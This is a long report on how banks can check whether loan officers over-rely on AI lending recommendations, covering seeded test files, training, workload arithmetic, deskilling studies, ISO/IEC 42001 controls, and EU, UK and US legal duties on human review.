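A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a reviewing officer tell wrong recommendations from right ones, so she can only respond by following the model less often. If the model is right on 950 of 1,000 files and the warning leads her to override one recommendation in ten at random, she will, on average, correct five errors and introduce 95.

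Now suppose the bank has checked the model's past recommendations and found that it treats any gap in income as a loss of trade. Of the 1,000 files, 40 come from seasonal businesses with such a gap, and the model is wrong on 24 of them. If the officer overrode all 40, she would correct 24 errors and introduce 16. Training can also teach her to check whether the same gap appears in the previous year's statements. If it does in 20 of the 24 files the model got wrong and two of the 16 it got right, overriding only those 22 would correct 20 errors and introduce two.

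Training therefore has to cover which files the model gets wrong, how often, and what evidence reveals the error. The bank has to repeat the analysis whenever it changes the model. The bank's records will show more about bad approvals than bad declines, so for declines it may have to rely on mistakes that documents can prove, such as a misread income figure.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues that supports this approach. A brief lesson on how a model's performance can vary between kinds of data reduced people's overreliance on the model in cases unlike its training data. By contrast, the doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of broader AI training still accepted many flawed recommendations. The two experiments differ too much to prove that specific training works better, but the arithmetic above is a reason to prefer it.

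### Helping reviewers judge their own skill

The officer also has to know how good her own judgement is. Gaole He and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested a tutorial meant to teach people to assess their own judgement. They gave 249 people six logic questions. Participants answered each question, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of the six. Participants then estimated how many they had got right.

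People who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32 per cent of disagreements, compared with 53 per cent for those who estimated it correctly. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) concludes that people can rely too little on AI because they misjudge their own competence, and too much because they misjudge the AI's.

About half the participants then took a four-question tutorial, which gave them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Everyone finished with six more questions. The results for people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score were:

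| | Had underestimated their score | Had overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

The gains among overestimators were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made underestimators feel superior to the AI, but this group switched to the AI's answer about as often after the tutorial as before.

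Luck could explain much of the change. With only six questions, some people score unusually well by chance and so underestimate their score. They will usually do worse on the next six, with or without a tutorial. The average error in people's estimates of their own scores also fell, from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But this calculation left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so chance alone would have produced some improvement. When He and colleagues compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the last six questions.

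A bank could give its officers better feedback by using more practice cases and grouping them by type. It could tell an officer, for example, that she was right on 45 of 60 files from seasonal businesses and the model on 36. It should also tell her how often the model is wrong in ordinary work, because a course built around the model's failures can make the model look worse than it is. In the Delft tutorial, the AI was wrong on half the questions, compared with a third in the rest of the experiment.

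### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

An officer may check practice files more carefully than real ones, so the bank can test her ordinary work with seeded cases, which are files with known answers placed among the real ones. Some contain a wrong recommendation, and the bank records whether she catches it.

Many airports test their security screeners in a similar way, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. If it was, she must examine the bag again with the fake image removed. The main measure is the hit rate, the share of fake threats that she detects. The fakes also give her practice, since real bombs are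 extremely rare and people are worse at spotting rare targets.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested. By their formula for predicting reliability, a screener would need about 170 tests to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. A loan officer who received one seeded case each working day would need 20 weeks to complete 100 cases and 78 weeks to complete 390. A bank can therefore assess a team's performance much sooner than it can fairly assess one officer's.

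Hit rates also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. But the X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the results show that fake threats can measure how well people search without automated help, which is not quite the same as how well they catch an AI's mistakes.

Seeded cases stop working if people can recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images containing fake threats. They judged 34 per cent to have visible flaws or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of threats. A loan officer might similarly recognise a seeded file by its missing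 correspondence or the font on a payslip.

The cases also have to be hard enough, because when nearly everyone catches nearly every fake, it is hard to tell from their scores who is better at the job. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to detect.

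Adding too many wrong recommendations can also change how the officer reviews files. Suppose the model is wrong on ten of 1,000 real files and the bank adds 100 files with seeded errors. The officer now sees a wrong recommendation in one file out of ten instead of one in 100. She may reasonably become more suspicious, and so catch more errors than usual but also reject more correct recommendations. Airports also show screeners far more fake threats than real ones, but they do it all year, so the hit rate measures performance under normal working conditions. A bank that adds the errors for only one week learns little about how the officer reviews files during the rest of the year.

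Some seeded cases should have correct recommendations, because an officer who overrode every recommendation would catch every seeded error. With both correct and incorrect recommendations, the bank can measure overreliance and underreliance and use the results as audit evidence.

### Keeping seeded errors away from real applicants

A screener can simply look at the bag again after a fake threat disappears. A wrong loan decision is harder to undo once a letter has gone out, so a bank needs stronger safeguards:

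1. Use an invented applicant or an anonymised copy of a closed file. Never put a deliberately wrong recommendation on a live application.
2. Give each seeded file a hidden code that prevents the decision from triggering a payment, a letter or a report to a credit bureau. Test this block before using any seeded files.
3. Tell the officer the right answer as soon as she records her decision.
4. Have someone outside her team check every day that no seeded file remains in the queue or in the data used to retrain the model.
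5. Stop seeding when a backlog is delaying real applicants.

A careful officer may want to phone the applicant in a seeded case, so the bank must either have someone ready to play the applicant or use only errors that the officer can find in the documents. The bank should also tell officers that it uses seeded cases, without saying which files they are. Buser and colleagues' screeners likewise knew that they were being monitored.

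Hospitals can train doctors on old scans with confirmed diagnoses. They should not give a doctor wrong advice about a current patient, even if they plan to correct it immediately, because she may act on it before the correction appears, or the correction may fail to appear.

### How long a review takes

A reviewer who has 120 files to review in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If breaks, meetings and training take 90 minutes, she has three and a quarter minutes.

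Suppose an independent check takes 20 minutes: eight to read the bank statements, three to compare them with the application, six to telephone the applicant and three to record the decision. These figures are only illustrative, and a bank should time its own officers on files they check properly. It can then work out how many it needs:

officers needed = files × minutes per file ÷ minutes each officer has for review

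Checking 120 files a day at 20 minutes each takes 2,400 minutes. An officer has 390 minutes a day for review, so the bank needs seven officers (2,400 ÷ 390 is about 6.2). One officer could check only 19 files a day. If she had to clear all 120, she could spend 20 minutes on each of 11 files and about 90 seconds on each of the others. The bank would do better to choose those 11 deliberately and treat the other 109 as automated decisions, with the monitoring that automation requires.

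An average workload doesn't show how little time officers have for each file on busy days. If 180 files arrive in a day, an officer working alone has just over two minutes for each, while a team of seven has about 15. The bank should decide in advance whether files will wait or receive a shorter check, because otherwise the officers will have to make that choice under pressure.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee a proper check. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still accepted flawed advice. An officer whose pay depends on the number of files she completes also has a reason to hurry. Long stretches of the same work may reduce attention. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed positions about every 20 minutes, although the study didn't test whether this helped. A loan officer could alternate between reviewing files and calling applicants.

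### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Even an officer with enough time may become worse at judging files if she always has an AI recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of this loss of skill among clinicians and found only one study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Afterwards, the date of a patient's appointment determined whether the AI was on.

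The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the doctors began using AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

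The study doesn't show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of centres without AI and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

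When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, still below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. It would also be surprising if AI had eroded those skills that quickly.

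A separate trial in Norway, with different doctors and a different AI system, found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

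| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last periods. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent. Their results also didn't improve with AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden some loss.

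When the researchers measured how the doctors performed without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may therefore be temporary.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in adenoma detection in colonoscopies without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, cautions that it covered only one centre and that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, notes that doctors found more large adenomas, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate, in colonoscopies without AI. It suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths. An observational study can't establish this, but a bank should still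 count the serious errors its officers catch as well as the total number.

### Practising without recommendations

Regular work without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' unaided skills. In the Polish study, doctors did almost half their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Budzyń and colleagues suggest explainable AI and cognitive forcing as possible remedies, but they didn't test either.

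Unaided work may help more if it comes with feedback. A bank could give each officer one closed file a day with a known answer and no AI recommendation, then show her the answer once she has decided. At 20 minutes a file, this would take about 5 per cent of her review time. The bank could also use the results to check whether officers' own judgement was getting worse. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent, it would need about 360 decisions from each of the two periods it compared. For each period, a team of ten would take just over seven weeks to make that many decisions, and one officer would take more than a year.

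## Building the controls into an ISO/IEC 42001 management system

A bank can introduce seeded cases and practice files, then let them lapse when a backlog builds up or the person who ran them leaves. A management system makes this less likely. It consists of the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews that keep an organisation doing what it has decided to do. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI this way. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system.

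ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI. It doesn't show that a bank's lending model is accurate, or that its loan officers notice when the model is wrong. The bank has to test those things itself, and can make the tests part of its management system.

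### From risk assessment to correction

Under the standard's opening clauses, which iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023) reproduces, the bank decides which of its activities the management system covers. Its top managers set an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The rest of the work forms a cycle:

1. The bank assesses its risks. It estimates how likely each one is and how badly it would affect the bank, individuals and society. One risk is that officers turn away good applicants because the model wrongly recommends it.
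2. It assesses the AI system's impact on people, including the effects of foreseeable misuse.
3. It chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, and compares them with the list in Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any it needs.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one. Managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.
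5. It puts the controls into operation and documents the results.
6. It monitors performance, and internal auditors check the management system.
7. Senior managers review whether the management system is working.
8. When the bank finds that it has failed to meet a requirement, it takes corrective action, which means removing the cause so that the failure doesn't happen again.

The statement of applicability is the most useful of these documents to an outsider. The bank may exclude an Annex A control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, but it must explain why in writing. It can also add its own controls. For example, Annex A has no control called "seeded cases", so a bank that wants to use them must add them or include them in a broader control.

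ISO's *AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) gives guidance on the second step. The final draft, which ISO circulated in January 2025, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider didn't intend but that can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". An officer who has 120 files to clear in a day and accepts nearly every recommendation fits that definition. A bank that lists only deliberate misuse, such as an officer entering false figures, leaves out the more likely problem.

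The draft also recommends reassessing the impact before certain changes, including those to a system's users, data, performance or operating environment. A bank should do this before cutting its review team from seven officers to three, not only when it installs a new model, because the same model may do more harm with fewer reviewers.

### The controls that bear on reliance

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, numbered A.2 to A.10. They cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and relationships with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on each control under a matching number, so B.9.3 goes with A.9.3. *Implementation of 42001*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, explains that the controls use "shall" while the guidance mostly uses "should".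 The bank must therefore consider the guidance, but it has some freedom in how it carries out each control.

AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) lists the numbers and titles of all 38 controls. These are the ones that matter most for reliance, with examples of what a lender could do under each:

| Control | What a lender could do |
|---|---|
| A.9.2 Processes for responsible use of AI systems | Specify when an officer must open the bank statements or phone the applicant, and when she may override |
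| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use of AI systems | Set a target for the share of wrong recommendations that officers catch |
| A.9.4 Intended use of the AI system | Define which applicants and loan sizes the model is for, and whether it advises or decides |
| A.4.6 Human resources | Work out how many officers the review needs and what they must know |
| A.5.4 Assessing AI system impact on individuals and groups of individuals | Estimate the harm to applicants whom the bank wrongly declines |
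| A.6.2.6 AI system operation and monitoring | Track the model's errors and the officers' overrides by type of file |
| A.6.2.8 AI system recording of event logs | Store each recommendation with the model version and the time |
| A.8.2 System documentation and information for users | Tell officers where the model fails and what its scores mean |

The three controls under A.9 serve different purposes. Officers can follow a process under A.9.2 perfectly and still miss most of the model's errors. The bank would discover this only if it had set an objective under A.9.3 and measured the result. A.9.4 concerns whether the bank uses the system as intended. If the model is supposed to advise, but officers have 90 seconds a file and accept almost all of its recommendations, the bank is in practice using it to make decisions.

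Competence also has its own clause in the main text, 7.2. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, notes that an organisation must ensure its people maintain appropriate competence and must keep evidence of it. A certificate of attendance is weak evidence that an officer can recognise a wrong recommendation. The officer's results on practice files from seasonal businesses would be better evidence.

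To measure reliance, the bank's event log needs to record the officer's first and final decisions as well as the model's recommendation. The bank also has to link these records to the eventual outcome or, for a seeded case, the known answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists incomplete data and a lack of traceability between systems among the ways oversight technology can fail, and it includes a template for documenting oversight.

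### Working one control through

Suppose the bank's objective under A.9.3 is that officers catch at least 80 per cent of the model's wrong recommendations. It has ten officers, who review every file, and the model is right on 95 per cent of files. The bank adds a control based on seeded cases, with the safeguards described earlier:

| Element | What the bank writes down |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Each officer receives three seeded files a week, one with a wrong recommendation and two with right ones |
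| Owner | The head of credit risk, who can reduce caseloads or suspend the model's recommendations |
| Measures | The share of wrong recommendations that officers override, and the share of right ones |
| Threshold | Investigate if, over 12 weeks, the team overrides fewer than 88 of 120 wrong recommendations or more than ten of 240 right ones |
| Record | The model version, recommendation, known answer, officer's decision, documents opened and time taken |
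| Corrective action | Find out why officers missed the errors, remove the cause and retest on the same kind of file |

At 20 minutes a file, the seeded cases take each officer an hour a week, or about 3 per cent of her review time. An officer who reviews 19 files a day already sees about five wrong recommendations a week, so one more is unlikely to make her much more suspicious.

The owner shouldn't be the manager responsible for how quickly officers clear files, because the obvious remedy for a poor result may be to slow them down. The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* has separate entries for overseers' competence, authority and responsibility. Authority is the easiest of these to overlook. If the head of credit risk could only report the missed errors, the caseload might stay the same.

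The first threshold is lower than the 80 per cent target to allow for chance. A team that catches 80 per cent of errors in the long run would catch 96 out of 120 on average, but fewer than 88 in about 3 per cent of 12-week periods. A team whose true rate had fallen to 65 per cent would catch fewer than 88 about 97 per cent of the time. Each officer sees only 12 wrong seeded recommendations in that period, so the bank shouldn't use this test to judge individuals.

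The second threshold stops officers from meeting the first by overriding everything. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, officers who catch 80 per cent of its errors do net harm when they overturn more than about 4.2 per cent of its right answers, or ten out of 240. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so a bank for which defaults cost more than wrongly declined loans should set separate limits for approvals and declines.

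Suppose the team catches only 78 of the 120 errors. The head of credit risk sorts the results and finds that 40 of the cases involved seasonal businesses with a gap in income. Officers caught 14 of those 40, but 64 of the other 80. The bank teaches officers to compare the gap with the previous year's statements and adds a link to those statements on the screen. It closes the corrective action only if the team catches at least 28 of the next 40 seasonal cases.

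If most of the misses had come on days when officers had too many files, the remedy would have been more staff or fewer files. In either case, the same weakness may have harmed real applicants, so the bank should recheck recent decisions on seasonal businesses and have a second officer review new ones until the retest is complete.

The bank should also write the thresholds into its procedures as requirements. The standard defines a nonconformity as a failure to meet a requirement, so a result below the threshold would then clearly call for corrective action. Internal auditors can check whether the bank followed up each poor result, and senior managers can see whether the remedies worked.

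### What a certificate shows

Certification is voluntary. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The certificate gives a customer some assurance that the bank has assessed its risks, assigned responsibilities and audited itself. This assurance is useful because a bank without a management system may have nobody responsible for checking whether its officers catch errors.

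An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is much weaker evidence about the lending model or the officers than about the management system. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, explains that assessors determine whether an organisation meets the requirements for its management system and do not certify the safety or security of the AI it has deployed.

A bank can meet those requirements without ever measuring overreliance. The standard lets organisations set their own AI objectives, and Davies points out that they can choose what they monitor. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Suppose a bank identifies overreliance as a risk, chooses training as the control and sets the objective that every officer completes an annual course. If every officer completes the course,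 the bank has met its objective, even if the officers then accept most of the model's wrong recommendations.

A good auditor might object that attendance is poor evidence that the risk has fallen, since the bank has to evaluate whether its actions against a risk are effective. The standard includes a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. But it doesn't require the bank to test officers with wrong recommendations, so how far the auditor presses the point is partly a matter of judgement.

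*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes the same problem with checklists. An organisation might tick off that it has made overseers aware of their tendency to overtrust AI, trained them and given them a stop button. It could instead observe them at work and record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The trained doctors in Pakistan who accepted flawed recommendations would have passed the training item on such a checklist. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), a certification body's plain-English list of the controls, also warns that answering "yes" to every item doesn't guarantee a certificate.

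The scope of a certificate can also mislead, because an organisation decides what its management system covers. A bank could certify the department that runs its customer chatbot and leave out lending. Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore ask for its scope, the statement of applicability, the objectives the bank set for its reviewers, and the latest results.

The quality of the audit also matters. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Davies advises choosing a certifier registered with the national accreditation body, which checks certifiers' competence. Such schemes are new. Singapore's began on 17 February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on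 adoption as thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. There is therefore little basis yet for judging whether certified organisations manage AI better than others.

CEN, a European standards body, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026. The European edition, whose opening pages iTeh Standards reproduces, leaves the text unchanged. National standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption didn't make the standard law, and Davies warns that following an ISO standard is no substitute for complying with local laws. In the European Union, those laws include the AI Act.

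### The case for flexibility

Letting organisations choose their own objectives is reasonable because the same standard applies to a hospital, a bank and a three-person firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters. A required catch rate would also be meaningless for a system that acts without a reviewer, and hard to define for advice on which experts reasonably disagree.

Researchers also disagree on how to measure overreliance. The loan officer in the earlier example of 1,000 files had an overreliance rate of 60 or 80 per cent, depending on the method. If the standard had fixed one method in 2023, organisations might now be stuck with a poor one.

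If a lender's only officer received one wrong seeded recommendation a week, the lender would need more than two years to collect 120 results. It might learn more by having someone outside the firm recheck 50 of her decisions. Davies thinks the standard's lack of detail will suit organisations that are already developing their own frameworks, but not those that want a complete template.

These arguments are strong against a universal measure or threshold, but weaker against requiring every organisation that relies on human review to choose a test of whether the review works and record the results. The hospital, the bank and the small lender could each choose a different test, and a customer would at least know that one existed. A bank can impose this rule on itself by writing it into its AI policy.

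### Other guidance on human oversight

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives more attention to the division of work between people and AI. It has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, each divided into numbered outcomes. Several bear directly on reliance:

- Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define and differentiate people's roles and responsibilities when they work with AI or oversee it.
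- Map 2.2 covers documenting the limits of what a system knows, and how people may use and oversee its output.
- Map 3.4 concerns whether operators are proficient with the system.
- Map 3.5 calls for an organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight.
- Manage 4.1 includes appeals and overrides in monitoring after deployment.

NIST has published a crosswalk, or table of correspondences, between this framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It is useful for a bank that follows both, but it refers to controls by their Annex B numbers and gives some of them the wrong titles. For example, one row lists B.2.2 as "Customers" instead of "AI policy".

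The crosswalk links Map 3.5, on human oversight, to guidance on design processes, technical documentation and information for users, but not to guidance on monitoring or event logs. Because of this gap, a bank that followed only those links could have a good description of its review process but no figures on how well it works. The results of seeded cases fit better under B.6.2.6, the guidance on monitoring, which the crosswalk links to Manage 4.1.

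A second NIST crosswalk covers a draft of ISO/IEC 42005. It links no part of that draft to Measure 1, which concerns choosing methods and metrics, or to any part of Manage. An impact assessment can therefore help a bank identify overreliance as a possible harm, but the bank will need other sources to decide how to measure and reduce it.

ISO and IEC have also drafted guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. The project began in August 2023, according to *Information technology*, the project record of the German standards body DIN. A draft appeared in November 2025, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the deadline for public comments.

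European standards bodies are working on a separate text, prEN 18229-3, the human-oversight part of a framework for trustworthy AI. DIN published an English draft in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments due by 7 October.

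## Meeting the legal duties on human review

The EU's AI Act will require banks to assign competent people to oversee their lending models. European data protection law gives loan applicants extra rights when a human reviewer contributes too little to the decision. American credit law doesn't require a human reviewer, but it does require banks to give applicants the real reasons for a rejection.

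### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the high-risk uses. They include evaluating people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt, and the list doesn't mention car or home insurance.

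The credit and insurance entries cover only systems that evaluate natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if the baker's shop is a company, a model built only to assess companies would not be high-risk, even if she personally backs the loan. If she is a sole trader, she counts as a natural person, but the draft excludes a system that uses only business data. A model that also examined her personal finances would probably be high-risk, as would one designed for both people and companies.

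The bank can't avoid the high-risk category by having an officer check the model's output, because her review doesn't change the model's purpose. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as a personal credit score normally does. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

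### Who must do what

The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds its own lending model is both. A bank that buys a high-risk model also takes on a provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies the model.

The provider's duties on human oversight are in Article 14 and the deployer's main duties are in Article 26. The European Commission publishes the current text on its web pages *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

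| Duty | Who has it | What it could mean for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Provider | Show officers which types of file the model often gets wrong |
| Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Provider | Warn officers about it where they make decisions |
| Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse the output | Provider | Let an officer record a different decision |
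| Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | Test officers on practice files and limit their caseloads |
| Monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a risk of the kind the Act defines | Deployer | Give someone the power to switch off recommendations |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Deployer | Store each recommendation with the model version |
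| Tell people that the system helps make decisions about them | Deployer | Put a notice in the loan application |

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but it requires little action against it. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, but awareness may not change what they do. The doctors in Pakistan accepted many flawed recommendations despite their AI training.

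The provider also can't control some of the main causes of overreliance. It can design a good screen, but the bank decides whether an officer has 20 minutes or 90 seconds for each file. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias or set a minimum time, and it leaves the bank free to organise its own resources. A regulator could still argue that an officer with 90 seconds a file lacks the "necessary support" the article requires.

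The Act has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, but no equivalent for lending. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Banks and insurers that must follow EU rules on internal governance meet the Act's general monitoring duty by complying with those rules, and they keep the system's automatic logs with the records that financial law already requires. This should avoid duplication, but the logs won't necessarily include the officer's first judgement, which a bank also needs if it wants to measure reliance.

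Before they first use one of the listed systems, lenders and insurers must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, as a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The assessment must describe the human oversight and what the organisation will do if a risk materialises.

### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

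A lender may be able to avoid the duties for longer. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A bank that installs a lending model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for years without following Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

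The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. A bank can more easily claim to have met this duty by offering its officers a course, whether or not they can recognise a wrong recommendation afterwards.

### When a score is itself the decision

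The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When a lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can at least give her side of the case, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

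In December 2023, the Court of Justice's judgment in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

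The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the agency would owe applicants no explanation under the rules on automated decisions because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated.

In *Crediting Humans*, a study of human review in consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) read the judgment broadly. In their view, a process still counts as automated if a person accepts the system's recommendation without further consideration. The judgment concerned a score from a separate company, so it is less clear how it applies when a bank's officer uses the bank's own model. But European data protection authorities had already advised that adding a token reviewer doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer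 must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The degree of reliance can therefore decide which rights an applicant has. The Court set no percentage, and an agreement rate alone would be a poor test. Suppose two officers each agree with the model on 91 per cent of files. One studies the bank statements and records her own judgement before she sees the score. The other opens the score first and spends 90 seconds on each file. Only the first officer has good evidence that she didn't just adopt the model's answer.

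The legal test also differs from the test of appropriate reliance. If an officer has no good way to spot the errors of a very accurate model and follows its every recommendation, her reliance is appropriate by the strategy-graded standard. But she also draws strongly on the model in the legal sense. Encouraging her to override a few recommendations at random would mostly add errors. The bank would do better to treat the decisions as automated and give applicants the rights that apply to automated decisions.

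### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Parliament rewrote the UK's version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes using personal data to predict whether someone will repay a loan.

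The reform makes it easier to automate significant decisions. A lender no longer needs to rely on contract, consent or specific legal authority, although strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. The lender must tell people about such automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

A loan officer is meaningfully involved if they call the baker, consider the burst pipe and can approve the loan, but not if they can only confirm the model's answer. Many reviewers fall between these cases, and the Act doesn't specify how much time or independent judgement is enough. A bank would be in a stronger position if it could show which documents its officers opened and how often their review changed a decision for a good reason.

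### Giving reasons in the United States

American lenders must explain why they refuse credit, whether a person or an AI system made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, entitle an applicant to the specific principal reasons. Telling her that she failed the bank's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score is not enough. For a small business like the bakery, the bank may instead tell the owner that she has a right to the reasons if she asks.

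The reasons must also be the real ones, so the bank has to know what part the officer and the model each played. The official commentary on Regulation B deals with this directly:

| How the bank declined the applicant | Where the stated reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score led to the refusal | The factors that the model scored |
| She passed the scoring stage, but an officer then declined her | The factors that the officer reviewed |
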